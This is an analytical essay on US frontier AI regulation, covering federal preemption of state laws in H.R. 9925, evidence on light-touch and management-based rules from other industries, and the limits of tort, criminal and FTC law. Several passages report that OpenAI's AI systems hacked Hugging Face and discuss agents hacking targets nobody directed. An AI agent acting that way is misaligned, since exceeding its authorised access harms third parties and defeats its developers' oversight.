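The word "new" in section 9(b) is also unclear. If it means obligations created after the federal act, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists those three laws as the clause's targets, which implies the opposite. A court would have to settle the meaning, and states and developers would have to guess until it did.

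The bill's ban on state rules also protects more companies than its duties cover. The duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those that also pass thresholds for revenue and spending. The ban protects any "artificial intelligence developer", defined as an entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. This difference may not matter much in the clauses on disclosure and audits, because they concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. But the clause on incident reporting has no such limit. If thieves copied a specialized biology model trained with less computing power than the threshold, its developer would have no duty under the bill to report the theft, and a state could not create one specifically for AI developers.

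The duties could also narrow over time. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with smaller training runs, only Congress could extend the duties to those models.

Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state law could provide that power nationally. Disobeying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The section would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. This would protect developers from improvised federal demands, but it would also remove any other powers the government might have used.

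On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes the preemption clause to set a minimum standard. State laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force, and the act would override weaker ones.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those that specifically target AI development | New duties on developers in three areas | Only those that protect less than the bill |
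| Time limit on preemption | Three years | None | Full text unreleased on 29 November |
| Type of preemption | Ceiling | Ceiling | Floor |

Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules, but says their scope and timing are uncertain because government is divided. At the December panel, Butler expected no such law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one.

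### The same audit under a ceiling and a floor

The bill's audit duty shows how much the clause matters. H.R. 9925 would class as "large" a developer that has trained a frontier model and, over three years, has had $2 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI development. Every year, that developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check that it follows its own safety framework. But it would not have to let a licensed body assess whether the framework is adequate, because that duty starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

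Suppose four states take different approaches to this developer. The states and their laws are invented, but the federal duty is the one in the bill.

| State's own rule | Result with a ceiling | Result with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| No audit law and no plans for one | Gains a compliance audit | Gains a compliance audit |
| The same compliance audit as the federal one | Keeps the audit under federal law | Keeps the audit |
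| A compliance audit and an assessment of whether the framework is adequate | Loses the assessment | Keeps both |
| No audit law yet, but likely to require both in 2028 | Gains the compliance audit but cannot add the assessment | Gains the compliance audit and can add the assessment |

The ceiling could lower protection nationally even though two states gain an audit and only one loses a protection it already has. A developer generally sells the same model across the country, so any weakness found under one state's law is also in the model people use elsewhere. If even one large state requires the stricter assessment and the developer complies, people in other states already get much of the benefit, and they would lose it under a ceiling. If no state has such a law or is likely to pass one, the federal audit is the same gain under either clause.

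Enforcement could change the result. Under H.R. 9925, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan's office defended a similar arrangement in the June draft as a single standard with several enforcers, which could still be enforced if the federal government failed to act. That is a serious argument for accepting a ceiling, because a modest audit requirement that dozens of officials can enforce may protect people better than a demanding one that a single state lacks the staff to enforce.

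A floor can also be hard to apply, because it is not always obvious which law is "more protective". One law might require an audit by a state-appointed auditor every two years, while another lets the company choose its auditor but requires a report every year. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption, under which courts set aside a state rule that contradicts a federal one. The closer Congress came to the strongest state law, the less it would matter whether the clause was a floor or a ceiling, at least until states wanted to respond to a new danger.

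### What the industry says a patchwork costs

Technology companies object to a floor because it lets state laws continue to differ. In a statement published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported H.R. 9925, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

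About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue. CCIA reasons that state laws slow AI adoption, that faster adoption would make the economy more productive, and that higher productivity would raise tax revenue. Each step rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and the figure is not an independent estimate. It also covers only the federal budget, so it doesn't subtract the cost of any harm the displaced laws would have prevented.

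Even if the estimate were right, it could not settle the argument over H.R. 9925, because Wagener estimated the effect of preempting state AI laws, and section 9(b) covers only three kinds of duty on developers. Removing a few companies' duties to publish safety plans and report incidents would save that much only if it sped up the use of AI across the whole economy. It might do so a little, if developers released better products sooner, but that is not enough reason to assume savings of $600 billion.

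The industry has a stronger argument when state rules conflict. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told the December panel that some state laws require services to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. A company can't resolve that conflict by following the stricter law. He also fears that states will define AI products differently. Both are real problems, but H.R. 9925 would do little about the first because it leaves the protection of minors to the states.

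EPIC replies first that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state's law, so companies that want a national rule have to get it from Congress. It also criticizes the March framework as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Butler accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but he disagrees with Schruers about how strict the common standard should be. A cost estimate that leaves out the benefits of state laws can't settle that disagreement.

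## Light-touch regulation and its record in other industries

A common standard for AI could bind companies without prescribing specific safety measures. Congress wrote such a rule for large chemical plants in 1990, after more than a dozen American accidents that could have been as deadly as the one in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. Managers must list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that the industry's trade association drew up a very similar programme at about the same time. Neither told plants which equipment to install or how safe they had to be. But only the statute was legally binding, and a company that ignored the programme risked at most losing its membership of the association.

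### Four kinds of duty

A legislature has four main ways to write a safety duty, not counting liability, which makes a company pay after harm occurs. Coglianese and Crum (2025) discuss AI examples of all four in *Leashes, not guardrails*.

- A prescriptive rule fixes the action to take or the result to reach. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring by governments, and sets standards for the data that developers may use to train certain systems.
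- A performance-based rule is a prescriptive rule that fixes only the result. A regulator could require an AI-assisted car brake to pass the same test as any other brake, however its makers designed it.
- A management-based rule requires the company to look for risks, plan for them, act on the plan and keep records. For high-risk systems, the AI Act demands a "continuous iterative process" of risk management over the system's whole life.
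- A disclosure rule requires the company to report or publish information and leaves others to act on it. Developers publish "model cards" with basic facts about a model, such as its type and training data. They have mostly done so voluntarily, but a law could make the cards compulsory.

Light-touch regulation usually consists of management-based and disclosure rules. Both can be binding, but they vary widely in what they require companies to do. Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, after the chemical industry negotiated with campaigners to head off outright bans. Factories that use large quantities of listed chemicals must report to the state every year, pay a fee and plan every two years how to use less, and a state-trained planner must certify the plan, according to *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (2010). But as Coglianese and Nash note, the act does not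 require a factory to follow its plan. The federal rule on chemical accidents is stricter because managers must carry out what they wrote. Whether companies must follow their own plans also matters in laws that require AI developers to have safety frameworks.

### The argument for leashes

Coglianese and Crum object to the word "guardrail" because they take it to mean a fixed barrier. A road guardrail keeps cars on a course that somebody chose in advance and, once installed, protects people without further human attention. They think the legal equivalent, a fixed ban or a required level of performance, is generally the wrong way to regulate AI.

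One argument against fixed rules for AI is that a regulator can write good ones only if it knows which actions or results are safe. This is feasible when products are similar, change slowly and cause harm in well-understood ways. AI systems do jobs as different as finding skin cancer and recommending films, and their designs and training data also vary widely. People keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks. Developers also know far more about their systems than regulators do.

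A fixed rule written without that knowledge may fail or do harm. If a law forbids developers to use any data on race, a model can still learn to discriminate by zip code, which often correlates with race, and the ban may stop its developer from checking for this. Rigid rules can also block useful inventions that nobody foresaw.

Coglianese and Crum instead propose compulsory management-based regulation with continuing human oversight. They compare it to a leash, which allows a dog to explore only because someone is holding the other end. Companies would have to document what each system is for and how it might fail, adopt procedures to reduce the risks, and keep watching for new ones after release. The law could require them to red-team their systems, meaning attack them in tests. It could also let regulators see the records and require outside auditors to review the plans.

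Coglianese and Crum give the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark street. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not tell what she was, and the person meant to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. They have the benefit of hindsight, but darkness is a well-known driving hazard.

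They would match the level of oversight to the risk. A film recommender may need none, while a tool that has leaked sensitive information may need frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the developer's plan. They also accept fixed rules for well-understood problems. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

Part of Coglianese and Crum's disagreement with people who call for guardrails is over the word itself, since a senator who asks for guardrails may want exactly the duties that Coglianese and Crum propose. Their substantive claim is that AI regulation should rely mainly on management-based rules. That is a claim about what kind of law to pass, so it does not support a government that calls AI too varied for fixed rules and then imposes no duty at all.

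The claim also fits AI as a whole better than it fits frontier models. Only a handful of companies build these models, and legislators worry most about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Regulators can prohibit the release of a model that can break into a bank's network without foreseeing everything else the model might do. They do need a reliable test, and Coglianese and Crum are right that performance tests are hardest to write for general-purpose models. But where such a test exists, the variety of AI is a weak reason not to use it.

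### Companies that write their own plans

Coglianese and Crum concede that, without continuing oversight, companies subject to planning rules may "go through the motions" and produce the required analyses as a formality. They propose that regulators or third parties audit the companies, and they want the law to specify what information auditors receive, since nobody can audit an algorithm without facts about its training or operation.

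Auditing does less to stop a harder problem, that a company writing its own plan also sets the standard it is audited against. A developer could promise a few easy tests, run them faithfully and pass every compliance audit. Coglianese and Crum answer that the regulator decides how demanding the planning duty is. It can require every plan to include certain practices and ask whether the company's goals match the public's. In riskier cases, it can require its approval of the plan and review how the plan works in practice.

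A regulator that knows too little to write good rules may also know too little to recognise a bad safety plan. But judging a plan is usually easier than writing one. A regulator that reads every developer's plan can see that one company tests for a danger the others ignore, and can ask the others why. Comparison fails only when all the developers overlook the same danger, which is a real possibility in a small industry whose companies hire from one another.

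### What compulsory planning achieved

Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The laws set no limit on pollution, yet plants subject to them cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing materials or processes. The EPA has separately estimated that an average source-reduction project lowers a plant's releases by 9 to 16 percent in its first year, so the extra projects could plausibly account for a real improvement.

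The main doubt is about how pollution was measured, because plants report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount. A plant that drops below the threshold stops reporting, and its remaining pollution disappears from the figures. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's progress report on the research project that produced Bennear's study, estimated that this effect might explain up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Bennear was aware of the problem and examined whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals. The Massachusetts estimate is still a reason to trust the direction of her result more than its exact size.

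The same project modeled when planning rules are likely to achieve a given reduction in risk more cheaply than other rules. They do best when companies differ widely, when the risk is hard to measure or its extent is uncertain, and when the regulator would need a lot of information to write a conventional rule. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions, though its developers are probably more alike than the factories were. But when a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether the plans are working. Bennear could count pounds of chemicals, but no comparable figure exists for the danger a frontier model poses.

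Evidence from other industries also favours planning rules to some extent. Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the United States made food producers plan for safety hazards. But Coglianese and Nash were more cautious in an earlier work, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They concluded that such strategies can bring improvements but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the "mainstay" of environmental protection. This weakens the case for making them the mainstay of AI safety, unless the alternatives for AI are much worse than they were for pollution.

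### Responsible Care

The chemical industry began its own programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and few people distinguished one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association therefore required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in total.

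The codes set no targets. Members had to reduce waste continually, but each decided how much and how, and a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Every year members graded their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. No outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

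King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions reports from 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. The dirtiest companies had the most to learn from the programme, so joining was not necessarily hypocritical, but they also had the most to gain from its good name.

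Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement because it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies. With that allowance, they could detect an effect only among the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme brought no visible benefit to members' emissions is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

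The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members' totals alone would have made Responsible Care look like a success. But non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have shielded companies from public pressure and shifted it to non-members, since a common code can make good and bad companies look alike from outside.

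The association's successor later changed Responsible Care. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that after Lenox presented follow-up research that year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King has since written that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He now thinks effective programmes need impartial checks and outside pressure, such as a threat of regulation.

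The scholar Joseph Rees studied the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry had few companies, and regulation limited competition among them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely and no federal regulator enforces their promises.

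Responsible Care tests voluntary self-regulation, so it can't show that light-touch laws fail, but it is useful to compare with Bennear's study. Both concern American factories that had to manage pollution without fixed targets, in overlapping years and with data from the same federal inventory of toxic releases. The factories under a legal duty improved more than their peers, while the companies under a trade association's code did not. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different samples and measures, but it points towards legal force mattering even when a rule is flexible.

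### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Nearly every proposal for flexible regulation relies on auditors, and companies usually choose and pay their own. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's most polluting plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The system looked strict on paper. Auditors could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit could have its water and electricity cut off.

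Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants could buy an audit for about $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably did not take them.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new audit system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

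Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. Under the new one, auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the experiment. Because their reporting changed with their incentives, it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms.

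The plants' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment did not measure how much each one contributed. A law that only assigned auditors at random, without the surprise checks, might achieve much less. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. In Gujarat, a second inspector could sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. The biggest difference for AI is that auditors have no equally settled way to measure whether a model is dangerous, and an honest auditor can miss a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

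The conflict of interest carries over to AI much better. H.R. 9925 would have each large developer hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did, and there are so few frontier developers that losing one client could badly hurt an audit firm. A central fund and randomly assigned auditors would cost little compared with a training run. The Gujarat trial is the best single piece of evidence on how to design an AI audit, although it is more useful for deciding who should pay the auditor than what the auditor should look for.

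### British bank supervision before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks before the financial crisis, had the legal powers that Responsible Care lacked. It could fine banks and restrict their business. Politicians and bankers often praised its style as light-touch. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on short-term borrowing in the money markets. In September 2007 customers queued outside its branches, and the government nationalised it in February 2008. In October 2008 the government also had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS.

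In the Turner Review of March 2009, FSA chairman Adair Turner found that the authority had assumed that markets would largely correct themselves and that a bank's managers were better placed than a regulator to judge its risks. Its supervisors had therefore focused on whether a bank had the right systems and procedures, and had seldom challenged its business model. Northern Rock could have clear reporting lines and still depend on lenders who might all withdraw their money in the same week.

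An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a risk committee, a safety framework and a testing schedule without asking whether the company should release the model. Adding a legal duty would not fix this, because the FSA's duties were already legal ones.

But light supervision was only part of the cause. Turner also blamed international capital rules, which were detailed and binding but required banks to hold too little capital against their trading. In the United States, federal examiners worked inside Citigroup's offices, and Citigroup still needed a rescue. Banks are also not much like AI developers. Bank supervisors had centuries of bank failures to learn from and could find a bank's weaknesses in its accounts. AI regulators have a much shorter record to learn from and nothing like a balance sheet, which makes it more tempting to focus on procedures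 and harder to spot mistakes.

### Boeing and the certification of the 737 MAX

American aviation law sets very detailed technical standards but is flexible about who checks compliance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and specialist knowledge to do it all itself. At Boeing, employees paid by the company judged on the government's behalf whether parts of its aircraft met the rules.

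Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In September 2020, a House of Representatives committee blamed Boeing's design and the FAA's weak oversight, and criticised the conflicts of interest in the delegation system. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

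Delegation saved the FAA work, but the agency relied on the company for the facts it needed to decide what to examine. Strict rules did not help much once the FAA misunderstood what the software could do. Congress kept the system, which would have been very expensive to replace, but in December 2020 it gave the FAA more control over which employees may act for the agency. It also barred the FAA from delegating some decisions about critical design features until the agency had checked the company's assumptions about how pilots would react.

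American regulators had delegated safety work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation cannot be the whole explanation. They could delegate partly because investigators publish the causes of crashes and engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy. Frontier AI developers also do most of the safety testing of their own products, but without comparable technical standards or a federal agency that could take over the work.

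## Whether existing law already supplies the guardrails

Frontier developers must already obey many laws that were not written with AI in mind. A company can owe damages if it carelessly injures someone or sells a defective product, and the government can take it to court for breaking into a computer or lying to its customers. Opponents of AI-specific safety rules can therefore argue that AI is already regulated by duties that courts enforce and companies can't cancel.

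General duties cover dangers that no legislator foresaw, and AI companies have no special part in drafting them. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies want to escape these duties, citing their requests for a regulator of their own, immunity from laws against collusion, and preemption of state law. Liability also gives a developer a financial reason to find and fix dangers before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out.

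### What a victim or prosecutor would have to prove

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anyone who sued over such an attack would most likely claim negligence, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), which lists breached companies, their customers and shareholders among the possible plaintiffs. The plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

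*Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, a piece by Douglas for insurers, names foreseeability and causation as the main difficulties in establishing liability, because models fail in unpredictable ways and outsiders can't easily see why. Courts also need some idea of what careful developers normally do. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. According to Weil, Frazier thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) while the norms of AI are still forming. If Frazier is right, opponents of new rules can't yet count on tort law to take the place of those rules.

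Under product liability law, a plaintiff sometimes does not have to prove carelessness. But when the claim is about a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable safer design existed, which is much the same question they ask in a negligence case. American courts also have not settled when software counts as a product.

Criminal law has a different gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, with prison terms of up to 20 years. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson compares AI to a tool, which nobody would blame for doing what someone told it to do. The comparison works well for a criminal who orders a model to hack a bank, but badly when an agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, hacks a company that nobody told it to attack. A prosecutor would then have to find a person with the necessary intent.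 Even Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece that favours prosecution, calls this a "potential loophole".

A victim can bring a civil claim under the same act if the loss qualifies. California has passed AB 316, which stops developers and users from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Experts told reporters that American law may not cover rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In September, a bipartisan group of senators pressed for new civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

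### Shavell's four factors

Even if a victim could always win, lawsuits might not be the best way to control a risk. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares liability with safety regulation as ways to prevent accidents. Which works better depends on four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

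The best reason to rely on liability for AI is that a company can choose the cheapest precautions if it understands its risks better than officials do and expects to pay for any harm that remains. Frontier developers know their own models better than regulators do, but they don't know more about every danger. For example, officials with access to classified weapons research may be better at judging whether a model's answers would help someone make a biological weapon.

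Lawsuits can also be cheaper than inspections, because courts are needed only after something goes wrong. Sending inspectors to check every household's icy steps would be absurd, but there are so few frontier developers that inspecting them would take a smaller staff than most regulators have.

How likely an AI company is to escape a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that AI harms will be fairly traceable to particular systems and the companies behind them. The Hugging Face attack fits that prediction, although OpenAI itself disclosed its models' role. Tracing would be much harder if a terrorist used a model's advice to make a pathogen, because investigators might never learn that a model had helped, let alone which one.

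Liability for frontier AI is weakest where companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, even according to the same pro-liability commentary. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should be constrained directly. Liability seems adequate for a chatbot's bad financial advice, but a model that might help cause an epidemic is closer to the hazards he had in mind. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape paying.

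### A developer that cannot pay

Economists call a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this weakens the company's incentive to take care.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and wants to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. Safeguards costing $1 billion would lower the chance to 0.4 percent. (All these numbers are invented.) The safeguards would reduce the expected harm by 0.6 percent of $500 billion, or $3 billion, which is well above their price. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so the safeguards would reduce its expected liability by only 0.6 percent of that, or $120 million. On liability alone, it would not buy them.

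In general, liability gives a developer reason to spend no more on a precaution than the resulting reduction in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller.

| Possible harm | Spending that would be worthwhile | Spending that liability encourages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Up to $60 million | Up to $60 million | 100% |
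| $100 billion | Up to $600 million | Up to $120 million | 20% |
| $500 billion | Up to $3 billion | Up to $120 million | 4% |

Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, further harm adds nothing to its incentive to take care. The developer also has too strong an incentive to release the model at all, which Shavell (2005) treats as a separate problem from careless design. Releasing the model without the safeguards carries $5 billion of expected harm but only $200 million of expected liability, so the developer would gain from the release if it expected a profit of $201 million before liability.

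The example leaves out the developer's reputation and the profits its owners hope to earn later, both of which a disaster might destroy. These give the developer more reason to be careful, but what its owners can lose is still limited. A court also couldn't seize money the developer had already spent on safeguards. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that a judgment-proof company can even take too much care under certain conditions. In this example, the effect only raises the most the developer would spend from $120 million to about $120.5 million.

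Larger damages awards would not close the gap. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish companies that can't pay from those that victims never manage to sue. If victims of some harm sue successfully only half the time, courts could in principle double the damages to restore the incentive. But a company with only $20 billion can't pay more than that, however large the award.

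A legislature could instead require developers to hold more assets or buy insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, but otherwise tends to make them less careful. Insurers would struggle to judge a developer's precautions without reliable tests of its models. Asset requirements avoid that problem but may shut out small companies. Both requirements would also be new legal duties, so neither fits a policy of relying on existing law.

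### When a safety promise becomes a deception

Consumer-protection law can apply before anyone is hurt. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. "Material" roughly means important enough to affect a consumer's choice.

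Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested. The FTC would have to prove that the company made the claim, that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that it mattered to them. It would not have to show that the model hurt anyone. Minnesota Lawyer notes that American authorities have already brought cases against companies for allegedly misrepresenting their cybersecurity safeguards.

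Section 5 gives some company promises a legal force that they lack on their own, but it mostly applies to specific statements about present practice. A statement like "We aim to test our models thoroughly" is hard to prove false. It is also harder to bring a case against a developer that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind than against one that lied from the start. And because deception law punishes companies for misleading people about their safeguards but doesn't require them to have any, a developer can openly withdraw a promise or never make one.

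If the FTC thinks a company has deceived consumers, it can demand documents and testimony and then issue a complaint. The company can settle by accepting an order, or contest the charges before an administrative judge, with an appeal to the commission and then to the courts. The commission can order the company to stop, and can also ask a federal court for an injunction.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. If a company breaches a final FTC order, a federal court can set a penalty for each breach. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks one of its formal rules on unfair or deceptive practices, or that does something the commission has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. In the second situation, the FTC must prove that the company knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty was $46,517 per violation in 2022,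 and it rises with inflation.

The FTC also has difficulty getting compensation for consumers. For years it used injunction suits to recover money from first-time violators, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The commission can still seek compensation after winning an administrative order, if it shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

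A developer will therefore often face little more than legal fees and an order not to do it again after its first false promise, though breaking that order can bring fines. The FTC could instead write a general rule about false AI safety claims and seek penalties for knowing violations. It would first need reason to believe that such claims were prevalent, and would have to offer hearings. The result would be an AI-specific rule, which relying on existing law is supposed to make unnecessary.

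### The FTC inquiry and the Super Intelligence Force

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said it started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and that the agency would probably examine harm to consumers from rogue systems. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC plans to question top executives.

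*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. At the end of that month, Baker Botts described the compulsory testimony and documents as still expected. The inquiry shows that officials are willing to use section 5, but it does not yet show that section 5 can make a developer safer.

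Ferguson prefers existing law partly because, he warns, companies may use safety rules to build an anti-competitive "moat". Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more revenue, so the risk is real. A legislature can reduce it by exempting small developers, as H.R. 9925 does with its thresholds. Liability can also distort competition. A start-up with $50 million in assets has much less to lose in court than an established rival, so it has less reason to pay for safeguards against a disaster that would bankrupt either of them.

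On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Ferguson as a vice chair. Baker Botts reports that one of its tasks is to consider whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

Clayton said on 17 October of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A court would still need a statute or a tort rule that makes the developer responsible. He also said the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. Because that would be a new duty, considering it suggests that officials don't expect to get the information they need under existing law.

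The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Such guidance could clarify when prosecutors would charge a developer over an agent's hacking, but they would still need to prove intent. On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for the accord's voluntary controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no decision on liability.

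### What existing law can do before the harm

Private plaintiffs have little chance of stopping a dangerous release in advance, because American courts generally require an injury that has happened or is imminent. *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (Kang, 2026) reports that lawyers were doubtful about suing over a future catastrophe.

The FTC has broader authority. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The commission can ask a court to stop a company that "is about to violate" the law, so it could argue that releasing a particular model would itself be unfair, even if the developer had told the truth about it. It would have to persuade a judge that serious harm was likely, without any agreed standard for how dangerous a model may be. A small chance of a huge disaster would fit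 that test poorly. The commission could also decide not to sue.

| Risk | Existing law that applies | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A developer lies about its safety testing | Section 5, deception | Before anyone is hurt |
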